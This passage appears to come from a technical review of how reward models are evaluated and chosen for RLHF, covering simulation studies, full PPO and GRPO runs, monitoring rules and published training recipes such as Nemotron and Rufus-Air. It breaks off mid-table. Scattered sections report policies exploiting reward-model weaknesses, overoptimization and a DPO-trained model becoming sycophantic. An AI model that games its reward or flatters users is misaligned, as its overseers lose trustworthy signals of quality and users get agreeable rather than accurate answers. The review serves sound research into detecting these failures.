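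Razin and colleagues analyze a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every answer. They prove that training it with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that gets almost every comparison wrong can be fast if that model scores a single good answer far above the rest. They also prove that which of two reward models works better can depend on the starting policy. In best-of-N, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal because only the order of the scores matters.

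#### The Pythia experiment

They tested this on a policy built from Pythia-2.8B, with ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the reference. They trained five reward models on the same number of prompts but varied the share of prompts whose preference pairs came from the policy's own answers. The other pairs used existing answers from UltraFeedback. They built a sixth by dividing the reference model's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which kept every ranking intact.

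| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on existing answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Built for low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Reference reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

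The experiments used RLOO to train the policy and repeated each run three times. After one epoch, the correlation with the gain in reference reward was 0.83 for reward variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 for accuracy on existing answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The policy improved more slowly with the perfectly accurate, low-variance reward model than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy reward model worked better than training directly on the reference reward.

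These correlations come from only six reward models. With that sample size, a correlation of 0.83 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.98, and −0.28 is compatible with a fairly strong positive relationship. The results also depend heavily on the one model that was built artificially. Variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rank the five trained models in exactly the same order, with a correlation above 0.99 when recalculated from the table, so those five can't show which of the two made a reward model better or worse for training the policy. Only the artificial model separates variance from accuracy, and it gave almost no signal on half of the prompts.

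That model might also do better under GRPO, which would undo the shrinking by dividing each group's scores by their standard deviation. The paper's GRPO runs used public reward models, not this one.

The finding in the last column is more secure. Of the five reward models, the one trained only on existing answers was the most accurate on such answers and the least accurate on the policy's own. Public benchmarks also consist of existing answers, so they can favor the wrong reward model. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this accuracy profile were poor at training policies and tended to cause overoptimization.

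Reward variance predicts early speed more than final quality. When training continued longer, the reference reward leveled off sooner in policies trained on the proxies than in those trained on the reference itself, and sometimes fell. High variance can also speed up learning in the wrong direction. In a second experiment, with four public reward models and several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training on it produced the largest increase in its own score. But it was inaccurate, and the reference reward didn't rise to match. The best of the four reward models depended on the policy.

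A team can measure reward variance with a small sample. Razin and colleagues sampled 10 answers to each of 500 prompts, scaled all 5,000 scores together to a standard deviation of 1, and averaged the variance within each prompt. On this scale, 0.63 means that about 63% of the variance is between answers to the same prompt and the rest is between prompts. This average can reveal a reward model that barely separates the policy's answers, but a team should use it to compare only reward models that are also accurate on those answers.

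The idea also applies to choosing prompts. *MMR1* (2025) selects prompts with high reward variance when training a model to reason about images and text.

### What a simulated human leaves out

In a simulation, the reference reward is correct by definition. For the sponge riddle, best-of-30,000 sampling eventually selected an answer about potholes damaging passing vehicles. The reference model scored that answer 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, so the experiment recorded an improvement, though few people would see it as one. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup measures how far the proxy is from the labels, but not how far the labels are from what people want. For example, a simulation can't show whether labelers prefer confident answers that happen to be wrong.

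The reference model may also share the proxy's mistakes. Both are language models trained on similar text, and either may not have seen answers like those the policy writes. Eisenstein and colleagues found evidence of this when they judged the same policies with two models. Judging with a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones showed less overoptimization than judging with PaLM 2, a separate language model that hadn't seen that data. Simulations with closely related models probably understate overoptimization, so a team running its own should use a reference model from a different family, trained on different preference data.

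Simulated labels also don't reproduce the pattern of human errors. Gao's team added no noise, and Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, whereas human errors concentrate on close or difficult pairs. When most labelers make the same mistake on the same kind of answer, every reward model in an ensemble learns that mistake.

Most of the policies in these experiments have 1 to 3 billion parameters, below the mid-sized range, and many of the proxies are far smaller than those teams would use now. The curves have had a similar shape across several model families, but the KL divergence at which the decline begins has to be measured again for each policy and reward model. Gao and colleagues also expected their formulas to fail for policies that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which the policies they tested could not do.

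## Full training runs: which tests predict the finished model

Simulations use another reward model to score a policy, while full training runs let researchers test it on real tasks, such as math problems, coding tests and chat. If a team trains the same policy several times and changes only the reward model, it can check whether the reward models that did best in earlier tests also produce the best policies. A single run can take days, so most studies compare fewer than 20 reward models.

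### Early doubts

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) made an early comparison of this kind using Tulu 2 13B, an open model built on Llama 2. It scored each policy on 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

One study compared PPO with DPO on five preference datasets, giving both methods the same starting model and data. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average. It was ahead by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but 2.5 points behind on truthfulness. The choice of data mattered more, since DPO policies scored from 54.7 when trained on Chatbot Arena votes to 61.0 when trained on UltraFeedback. PPO took three days, plus 10 hours to train the reward model, compared with 9 hours for DPO.

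They then ran PPO with four different reward models:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | PPO, average of 11 benchmarks | PPO, school math (GSM8K) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
| 13B, mixed data | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70B, mixed data | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score led to the worst policy. RewardBench scores differed by up to 19 points, but the policies differed by only 1.2. Best-of-16 was a somewhat better guide because it correctly ranked the 70B UltraFeedback model first. But it also ranked the other 70B model well above the 13B UltraFeedback model, and PPO reversed that order.

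Four reward models are too few to measure a correlation. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, got more comparisons out of ten. They trained all ten from Llama 3 8B Instruct, reversing a different share of the labels for each, and then optimized the same policy against each one. Every reward model took a turn as the reference for the other nine, which made 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved:

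$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average reference reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimized against the proxy, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimized against the reference. If $\pi_0$ scores 0, $\pi$ scores 1.4 and $\pi^*$ scores 2.0, the result is 0.7.

Accuracy on RewardBench correlated with this measure at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. The PPO correlation leaves about 60% of the variation unexplained, and reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies. Both correlations may overstate how well accuracy predicts results, because the ten reward models differed mainly in label noise, which is easy to detect from accuracy.

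Some of their other results can help a team design its own test:

- Accuracy on math questions had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results in math, but only 0.15 with PPO results in math. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts affect one another during PPO.
- For PPO, the most informative test pairs had a chosen answer near the top of the range and a rejected answer from the middle. For best-of-N, pairs of middling and poor answers were more informative. A team planning to use PPO should therefore include hard pairs in which both answers are decent.
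- Expected calibration error predicted almost nothing, with rank correlations of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO. These runs had no KL penalty, however, so overconfident scores couldn't weaken it as they would in a normal run.
- Taking the test answers from the policy itself didn't consistently help. The rank correlation was 0.65 instead of 0.61 for PPO, and 0.64 instead of 0.75 for best-of-N.

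The last result seems to conflict with the simulation by Razin and colleagues, in which the reward model that was most accurate on existing answers was the least accurate on the policy's own answers. The results possibly differ because the ten reward models came from the same checkpoint as the policy, so perhaps its answers resembled data that all ten had been trained on.

### RewardBench 2 and 17 PPO runs

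Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models work in practice. In the best-of-N test, Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The correlation between the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores and the benchmark results of their selected answers was 0.87. Scores on the factuality questions predicted these results best, and scores on the math questions predicted both math and coding results well.

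The correlation would probably be lower with a stronger policy. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger instruction-tuned models, but these got so many answers right that choosing among 16 answers made less difference. They used the weaker SFT model because its answers varied more in quality.

They then used 17 of their own reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. Before PPO, that model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks, and a DPO model trained on the Tulu preference data averaged 60.3.

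| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu lineage, Tulu data (some with Skywork data too) | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu lineage, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu lineage, reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

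The nine reward models in the first row match the policy in lineage and training prompts, and they all produced about equally good policies. Eight scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on the benchmark. The ninth scored 49.8, yet its policy reached 60.2. Most of the differences among these policies are probably noise, because two of the reward models had identical listed settings and their policies differed by 0.8 points.

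RewardBench 2 identified the three reward models trained on reversed preferences. Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPO results, recalculated from the published scores, is about 0.7. Without those three, it is about −0.7, because the highest-scoring reward models were the mismatched ones. RM-Bench, PPE and the original RewardBench show a similar pattern. These benchmarks are therefore useful for rejecting low-scoring reward models but unreliable for choosing one for PPO.

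The plateau around 60 doesn't prove that the nine reward models are equally good. PPO may have reached the limit of what this policy could learn from these prompts, and a benchmark average can miss differences in tone that users would notice. Malik and colleagues also report the best intermediate checkpoint from several settings, so a reward model that caused a late collapse could still appear to work well.

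Only two of the 17 PPO policies beat the DPO model, by 0.1 and 0.4 points. This advantage is smaller than the one Ivison and colleagues found, and a team with a tight budget could reasonably start with DPO.

### Lineage and prompts

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of the 17, but their policies improved on the starting model by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with the KL coefficient lowered from 0.05 to 0.0325, and the gap remained.

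Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 are mismatched even though they come from the same pretrained network, use the same tokenizer and differ only in later training. A team therefore can't assume that two Llama models are a safe match.

The problem probably starts during PPO training. The same three reward models had the top three best-of-16 results of the 17 on answers from the policy before PPO trained it, so inaccurate scoring of those answers doesn't seem to be the cause.

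One possible cause is PPO's critic. The PPO code that Ivison and colleagues describe starts the critic as a copy of the reward model. If the RewardBench 2 runs did the same, using a reward model from another lineage would also have meant using a mismatched critic. RLOO and GRPO have no critic and might avoid the problem, but the study didn't test them. Another possible cause is low reward variance on this policy's answers.

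The evidence for a lineage effect comes from three reward models, one base model and one policy. The language model Rufus-Air is a counterexample, since it was trained successfully with a reward model from another lineage. A lineage mismatch is therefore better treated as a warning sign than as a rule. Malik and colleagues advise teams to train a reward model from their own checkpoint, using the recipe of a high-scoring one, instead of downloading the finished model.

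Mismatched prompts did less damage. Policies trained with reward models that had the right lineage but only Skywork data scored about 2 points lower than the well-matched group. Ivison and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that their 13B UltraFeedback reward model did worse when PPO used prompts from other sources, even when the aim was to improve at math and the prompts were math questions. A 70B reward model did much better with such prompts, and with those from the GSM8K training set it raised the policy's math score from 46% to 62%.

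The effect of a change in prompts also depends on the policy. When Ivison and colleagues added math and coding prompts, the average score fell from 62.8 to 62.4 for Tulu 2 13B and from 65.8 to 58.9 for a policy built on Llama 3 8B. These are single runs, so an unstable run could explain the second drop, but no test of the reward model alone would have predicted it.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

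Generative reward models give their reasons, which a team can also check. Lai and colleagues compared two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that were almost equally accurate:

| Test | Label accuracy: Qwen3-14B | Label accuracy: RRM-32B | S-Corr: Qwen3-14B | S-Corr: RRM-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
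| PPE Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Two PPO runs each trained a Qwen3-8B policy, one with Qwen3-14B as the judge and the other with RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. On outside benchmarks, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

The proposed explanation is spurious correctness (S-Corr), the share of correct verdicts that the judge reached for the wrong reason. For example, suppose a user says that a presentation went terribly. The better answer is sympathetic and the worse one is clinical. A judge that prefers the sympathetic answer because it has bullet points gets the label right, but a policy trained on its verdicts may learn to write more bullet points.

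To measure this, they had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each label and then decide whether the judge's explanation identified the same decisive difference. They also defined a stricter kind of accuracy, the F-Score, which counts only correct verdicts with a matching reason:

$$\text{F-Score}=\text{label accuracy}\times(1-\text{S-Corr})$$

For RRM-32B on HelpSteer3, this is 74.7% × 0.41, or 30.6%. Qwen3-14B scores 44.5%.

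The F-Score on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the finished policies, compared with 0.37 for label accuracy. On the other two tests, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.96 for the F-Score, and 0.38 and 0.22 for label accuracy.

These correlations come from only seven judges, and RRM-32B strongly influences them. Without it, the HelpSteer3 correlations are 0.90 for the F-Score and 0.81 for label accuracy. The F-Score still does better on all three tests, but by less. The F-Score also gets some comparisons wrong. For example, training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone lowered its F-Score from 44.5% to 40.1%, yet the policy it trained scored slightly higher, at 59.4 instead of 59.1.

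The measure also depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and decided whether other explanations matched them. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest S-Corr of all the models tested, as expected when its explanations were compared with references it wrote itself. People checked only 53 of its matching decisions, though agreement was good (F1 = 0.90). A judge could also have a valid reason that the reference explanation doesn't mention.

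The RewardBench 2 figures in this study aren't comparable with the usual scores. Lai and colleagues split each four-answer question into three pairs and left out the Ties domain, so random guessing scores 50% instead of 25%. If the three comparisons were independent, 88% accuracy on pairs would mean about 68% accuracy on the four-answer questions.

#### Results by task

Lai and colleagues also trained judges with R-Align, their method of rewarding a verdict only if the reason matches too. The next table shows some scores for the resulting Qwen3-8B policies. AIME 2025 is a math competition, LiveCodeBench tests coding, IFBench tests precise instructions, and WildBench and Arena-Hard v2 test general chat.

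| Judge used in training | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFBench | WildBench | Arena-Hard v2 | Average of eight tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 67.6 | 50.8 | 32.0 | 72.8 | 26.5 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained as a judge | 64.8 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 79.4 | 46.6 | 58.1 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts | 58.3 | 47.4 | 30.3 | 84.3 | 53.1 | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 64.2 | 51.5 | 26.9 | 89.2 | 59.5 | 59.7 |
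| Qwen3-14B, untrained as a judge | 64.1 | 50.5 | 29.6 | 83.7 | 51.0 | 59.1 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts | 64.8 | 50.1 | 31.6 | 88.1 | 55.9 | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 67.2 | 49.4 | 31.6 | 92.6 | 60.2 | 61.7 |

Nearly all of the improvement was in chat. Math scores fell with every judge, an example of the alignment tax. The 8B R-Align judge produced the best average of the three 8B judges but the worst IFBench score in the table, 26.9, down from 32.0 before training. For a product that depends on exact formats, the untrained 8B judge would have been the better choice, despite its lower average.

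### Other attempts at a better test

More accurate generative judges can also produce worse policies. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* uses short stories to compare judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the reference model's labels at every size from 0.6B to 14B. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the verdict-only judges peaked higher. Some partly trained reasoning judges also produced better policies than their later, more accurate versions.

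The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The reference was a 32B model that agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of story pairs. A follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) tried to make accuracy a better measure by ignoring harmless mistakes. They argue that an answer scoring below the policy's average generally won't become more probable, so ranking it too high does little damage. Their harm-aware accuracy counts a mistake only if the rejected answer scores above both the chosen answer and the policy's average for that prompt. For example, if the policy averages 0.5, the chosen answer scores −0.2 and the rejected answer scores 0.1, only ordinary accuracy counts a mistake. If the rejected answer scored 0.9, both measures would count one.

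They trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models, running each combination three times. The new measure usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A reward model's scores stood in for true quality in these runs, and the policies were smaller than mid-sized. Even so, adjusting accuracy with the policy's own scores wasn't enough to make it a reliable guide.

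Matching the test to the intended use may help more. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its benchmark, which tests how well reward models follow individual users' preferences, correlates significantly more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks do.

### What a short trial run adds

A trial run tests the reward model together with the policy, prompts, algorithm and KL coefficient that the team plans to use. The lineage problem appeared only in PPO, and the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed even though that judge's accuracy looked normal.

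*EnGRICH* (2026) trains the same starting policy with GRPO for 100 steps on each of four frozen reward models, using the same prompts and settings. Evaluators independent of the reward models then score the finished policies. A team could copy this design with the two or three candidates that pass its static tests, and add a DPO run as a baseline that needs less compute.

Such a trial can detect only fairly large differences. In the RewardBench 2 runs, changing the lineage lowered scores by 3 to 6 points, while two reward models with the same listed settings produced scores 0.8 points apart. A 4-point gap between candidates is therefore worth acting on, but a 1-point gap is worth acting on only if it persists when the team repeats the runs with different random seeds.

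The trial also has to be long enough to train at the full learning rate. Ivison and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 10% of steps, so a trial that stopped there would barely reach the full rate. A quarter of their three-day run would take about 18 hours. The trial should keep the full run's learning rate schedule, because compressing it would change how fast the policy learns.

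Another option is to run the whole schedule faster. Generating answers took more than 95% of the training time in these PPO runs. Generating them in batches of 512 instead of 64 cut the training time from 60 hours to 12 and lowered the average score by 0.6 points. That loss matters in a final model but is acceptable in a trial, as long as it affects all the candidates about equally.

Each candidate also needs a suitable KL coefficient. Ivison and colleagues found that lowering the coefficient sharply reduced the overall score with a 13B reward model, but a 70B reward model worked best at a lower value. They used 0.05 for the 13B model and 0.0325 for the 70B model. Comparing two reward models at a single coefficient could favor the one it suits better, so it is worth trying at least two values for each.

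### What to monitor and when to stop

The reward model's own score can't be the test of success, because it rose in both the good run and the bad run in the R-Align study. It is mainly useful for comparison with other measurements on a fixed set of prompts that the policy never trains on:

| What to measure | How | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | A judge from another model family compares new answers with the starting policy's, and people check a sample | The win rate falls while the reward rises |
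| Skills to protect | Automatic tests of math, code and precise instructions | A score drops below a limit set in advance |
| Style | Average length, and the share of answers with lists or headings | A rapid change that no one asked for |
| Distance from the start | KL divergence | A sudden jump, or a steady rise with no gain in quality |
| The reward model's accuracy | New labels on 100 to 200 pairs of the policy's latest answers | Accuracy approaches 50% |
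| A generative judge's reasons | People read 50 of its explanations | It keeps praising length or formatting |

The quality judge shouldn't be the model that labeled the preference data. Ivison and colleagues found that the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test, was highest at the lowest KL coefficient they tried, while math scores dropped. They think this happened because GPT-4 both labeled the reward model's training data and judged AlpacaEval 2.

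Stopping early is often better than finishing the run. In the story-writing experiments of *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, one policy trained with a 4B reasoning judge peaked at an Elo rating of 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the peak version's stories would beat the final version's in about 85% of comparisons judged by the reference model. With an untrained judge of the same size, the policy peaked lower but finished slightly higher, at 542. A team that compared only the final policies would have picked the untrained judge, even though the other judge had produced a better policy earlier in the run.

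The experiment evaluated the policy every 10 steps but saved its weights only every 50. A team that wants to return to the best version should save the weights at each evaluation, or at least often enough to have a checkpoint near peak performance.

When Ivison and colleagues continued their best run for three epochs, precise instruction following peaked after about 500 steps, or half an epoch, and school math peaked after one epoch, while the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was still rising at the end. No single stopping point was best for all three, so the team has to decide before the run which skills it is willing to leave below their peak.

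A single bad evaluation isn't enough reason to stop training. With 300 prompts and a true win rate of 60%, the standard error is about 2.8 points, so a fall from 62% to 58% could be chance. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about 1.5 points. A reasonable rule is to stop if the win rate falls at two or three evaluations in a row while the reward keeps rising, or if a protected skill is still below its limit on a retest. The team can then go back to the best saved checkpoint and test it on new prompts.

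A trial that ends without a decline doesn't guarantee that the full run will avoid one. In the story-writing experiments, a 100-step trial would have ended before either the 8B or the 4B policy began to decline. The full run therefore needs the same checks and stopping rules as the trial.

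## Reports from practice: how open-model teams build and check the reward

Teams that release open models often publish their training recipes too. These reports cover choices that controlled experiments rarely test, such as where to place training on a learned reward among half a dozen other stages. If a recipe produced a good model, its choices can work together, but readers can seldom tell which ones mattered, because few teams have the budget to repeat a large run with one choice changed, and teams rarely publish reports on failed runs.

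### From weekly labels to no reward model

For Llama 2 (2023), Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, since the two goals can conflict. It collected new human comparisons every week and retrained the reward models as the labels arrived, which kept them up to date with the improving chat model's answers. Few teams outside the largest companies can pay for new labels this often.

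The Allen Institute for AI stopped training its policies on a learned reward. It trains its Tulu 3 models and the 7B and 32B models in *Olmo 3* (2025) with SFT, then DPO on preference pairs, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The institute found that reinforcement learning helped Olmo 3 more after DPO than directly after SFT. Published recipes rarely include such a test of stage order.

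An earlier report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), describes training the 7B and 13B models on verifiable rewards, with each run's critic initialized from a reward model. The 1B and 32B models used GRPO, which has no critic, so they didn't need a reward model for initialization. After the first run, the 13B model scored lower on math than an earlier development version, so the institute added two more runs on math training sets. Published training stages can therefore include fixes that another team's model won't need.

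A policy trained without a reward model can still pick up unwanted preferences. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines Olmo 3's DPO data. For 125,000 pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one, without a judge. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs. In the annotation studies, always preferring the larger Qwen model's answers produced the best policy but the worst reward model, so such data suits a recipe that doesn't use a reward model.

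However, the 7B model's rate of sycophancy, or agreeing with users to please them, more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the verifiable-reward stage. In separate tests, training on only the GPT-judged pairs led to less sycophancy than training on only the unjudged pairs. Nobody had labeled the unjudged pairs for agreeableness, so the policy probably learned sycophancy from a difference between the two Qwen models' answers.

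### NVIDIA's generative judges

NVIDIA has kept using a learned reward and published several versions of it within a year. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. NVIDIA trained the much larger reward model from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, which uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token.

The judge reasons about two answers and then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also gives a ranking from 1 (the first answer is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). Its own training reward is

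$$R=-10\,I_{\text{format}}-|P_1-G_1|-|P_2-G_2|-|P_r-G_r|$$

where $P$ is the judge's prediction, $G$ is the label, and $I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format. Suppose the labels are 4 and 2 with a ranking of 2, and the judge gives 4 and 3 with a ranking of 3. The reward is −2. Unlike a reward for the verdict alone, this distinguishes a near miss from a bad one, though it still doesn't check the judge's reasons.

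NVIDIA trained the judge on HelpSteer3, synthetic safety examples and a commercially usable set of Chatbot Arena votes, including each pair in both orders. It tracked the judge's scores on RM-Bench, JudgeBench and an internal validation set, and all three rose during training. The full training runs showed that such tests are more useful for rejecting a bad judge than for choosing among good ones.

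During RLHF, the policy generated 16 answers to each prompt. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 judgments, so NVIDIA arranged the answers in a circle and compared each with the next, which took 16. Each answer was therefore shown first in one comparison and second in another, and its reward was the average of its two scores.

If the judge gave both answers the same score, the ranking broke the tie. With two scores of 4 and a ranking of 2, the first answer's score became 5.5 and the second's 2.5. This gap of 3 is wider than the gap of 1 between answers scored 5 and 4, so a tie could affect the policy more than a clear difference in scores.

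For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a 120B model, NVIDIA trained the judge to follow written principles and used these to guide the model's behavior on subjects such as safety and its own identity. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses Nano's prompts, judge recipe and length control but compares every pair of answers to get a better training signal. Neither report tests whether comparing every pair of answers works better than comparing them in a circle. Agreement between reports is also weaker evidence when one team has copied most of its recipe from another.

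The largest Nemotron 3 model, Ultra, has 550 billion parameters, well above the mid-sized range, but its report explains a change that also affects the smaller models in the family. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), larger and more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when that model was smaller or weaker. Judges that reason before scoring helped, but many failures remained. NVIDIA therefore built a new judge from Ultra's SFT checkpoint and trained it on more data. The report gives no measurements of the exploitation, so this is more an experienced team's observation than a result, though it fits the earlier evidence for larger reward models.

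Ultra's chat training ran in several rounds. After each one, NVIDIA tested the policy on internal chat benchmarks and collected data to target the weaknesses it found. NVIDIA could also change what the judge rewarded by giving it new principles, without retraining it. Changing the principles costs far less than collecting human labels every week, as Meta did for Llama 2, but the judge gets no new human feedback on the policy's latest answers unless NVIDIA adds it separately.

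NVIDIA then reused Ultra's judge for smaller models. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), which covers a mid-sized model, describes RLHF with a version of the judge that NVIDIA had also trained to reason more briefly.

### A teacher for chat

In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), NVIDIA reports that it first trained Super, a model with 120 billion parameters (12 billion active), on verifiable and learned rewards together, sending each prompt to the appropriate scorer. It then trained separate copies of the model as specialists, including an "alignment teacher" for chat.

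The alignment teacher's judge switched from comparing the policy's answers with one another to comparing each with an answer from Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. It averaged the scores on a set of rubrics. This gives every answer in a group the same point of comparison, but may become less informative if the policy learns to outperform Gemma easily. The report doesn't include a comparison of the two formats.

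Finally, NVIDIA transferred the specialists' skills to a single model by on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, and the teacher for that kind of prompt computes how probable each token would have been if it had written the answer itself. The training signal for token $y_t$ is

$$\hat A_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid c_t)-\log\pi_S(y_t\mid c_t)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_S$ is the student and $c_t$ is the text so far. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the signal is 0.69 and the student becomes more likely to write that token. No reward model takes part in this stage, but its errors can still reach the student through the teacher.

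Some benchmarks peaked within a few distillation steps and then declined. NVIDIA split the distillation stage in two, starting with the skills that improved fastest. Chat improved more slowly, so NVIDIA raised the alignment teacher's share of the prompts from 20% in the first part to 30% in the second.

The results show why one chat score isn't enough. On NVIDIA's internal chat benchmark, where Gemini 3.1 Pro is the judge, 3.5 Super won 52.7% of comparisons and the much larger Ultra 34.3%. People who voted on Text Arena saw no such lead:

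| Text Arena rating | Nemotron 3.5 Super | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjusted for style | 1420 ± 12 | 1426 ± 7 |
| Adjusted for factuality | 1441 ± 20 | 1386 ± 12 |
| No adjustment | 1413 ± 12 | 1445 ± 7 |

Super's ratings are preliminary and come from 2,328 votes. Matching a model with more than four times as many active parameters would be a good result, but the 18-point lead under an AI judge overstated how well Super did with voters.

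### Rufus-Air: borrowing a small reward model

Most teams can't train a 235B judge. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon used a downloaded 8B scalar reward model instead. The team's policy started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a model at the upper edge of mid-sized, with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. The team commissioned no human labels and took all of its SFT data from 17 public datasets.

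Training had eight stages: SFT, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding, instruction following, general tool use, coding agents and search agents, and finally RLHF. RLHF was meant to fix two problems left by the earlier stages. Answers had grown longer without becoming more useful, and none of those stages explicitly checked the final answer for harmful or incoherent content.

The Amazon team used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the models described under annotation studies, to provide the reward. The Llama version of the same size has better benchmark scores, but the team did not report trying it. They trained the policy with GRPO on 768 prompts at a time, with five answers to each. The run used eight nodes of eight H200 GPUs, plus one node for the reward model.

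#### Choosing the prompts

Chang and colleagues considered prompts from three public preference datasets. They removed pairs with empty or otherwise broken answers, then scored the remaining answers with the reward model:

| Dataset | Pairs kept | Average chosen score | Average rejected score | Gap | Tokens per chosen answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 4.98 | 1,055 |
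| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 6.65 | 439 |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 4.18 | 79 |

Three choices failed in trial runs:

- All of the HH-RLHF prompts, without the filter, damaged other skills, most visibly coding and instruction following.
- HelpSteer3 prompts were too broad and complex for the reward model to score reliably. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.
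- Instruction-following and agent prompts didn't work because the reward model couldn't tell whether an answer had met complicated constraints.

They settled on the filtered HH-RLHF prompts, a surprising choice because HH-RLHF is the oldest and simplest of the three datasets and has the narrowest gap between chosen and rejected answers. A team that picked prompts by how well the reward model separated the existing answers would have chosen HelpSteer3, which has the widest gap but failed. The policy writes different answers from those in the dataset, and the reward model may have judged the policy's answers less well.

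The third failure matches the benchmark results, in which precise instructions were the hardest domain for most reward models. The second may be due more to this reward model than to HelpSteer3. NVIDIA also used HelpSteer3 prompts for Nemotron 3 Nano, but its judge was about 30 times as large as this reward model and could reason before scoring. The two runs differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but a small scalar model probably needs simpler prompts.

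It's less clear why the filter helped. RLHF used only the prompts, so removing pairs with broken answers could help only if those answers tended to come with bad prompts.

#### Results

The team tracked the training reward, answer length and the reward model's score on prompts from Arena-Hard v2, a chat benchmark. Both reward curves came from the model that the policy was learning to please, so neither could have revealed overoptimization. The win rates on Arena-Hard v2 are better evidence because Claude Sonnet 4 judged them:

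| Model | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before RLHF | 83.1 | 38.6 |
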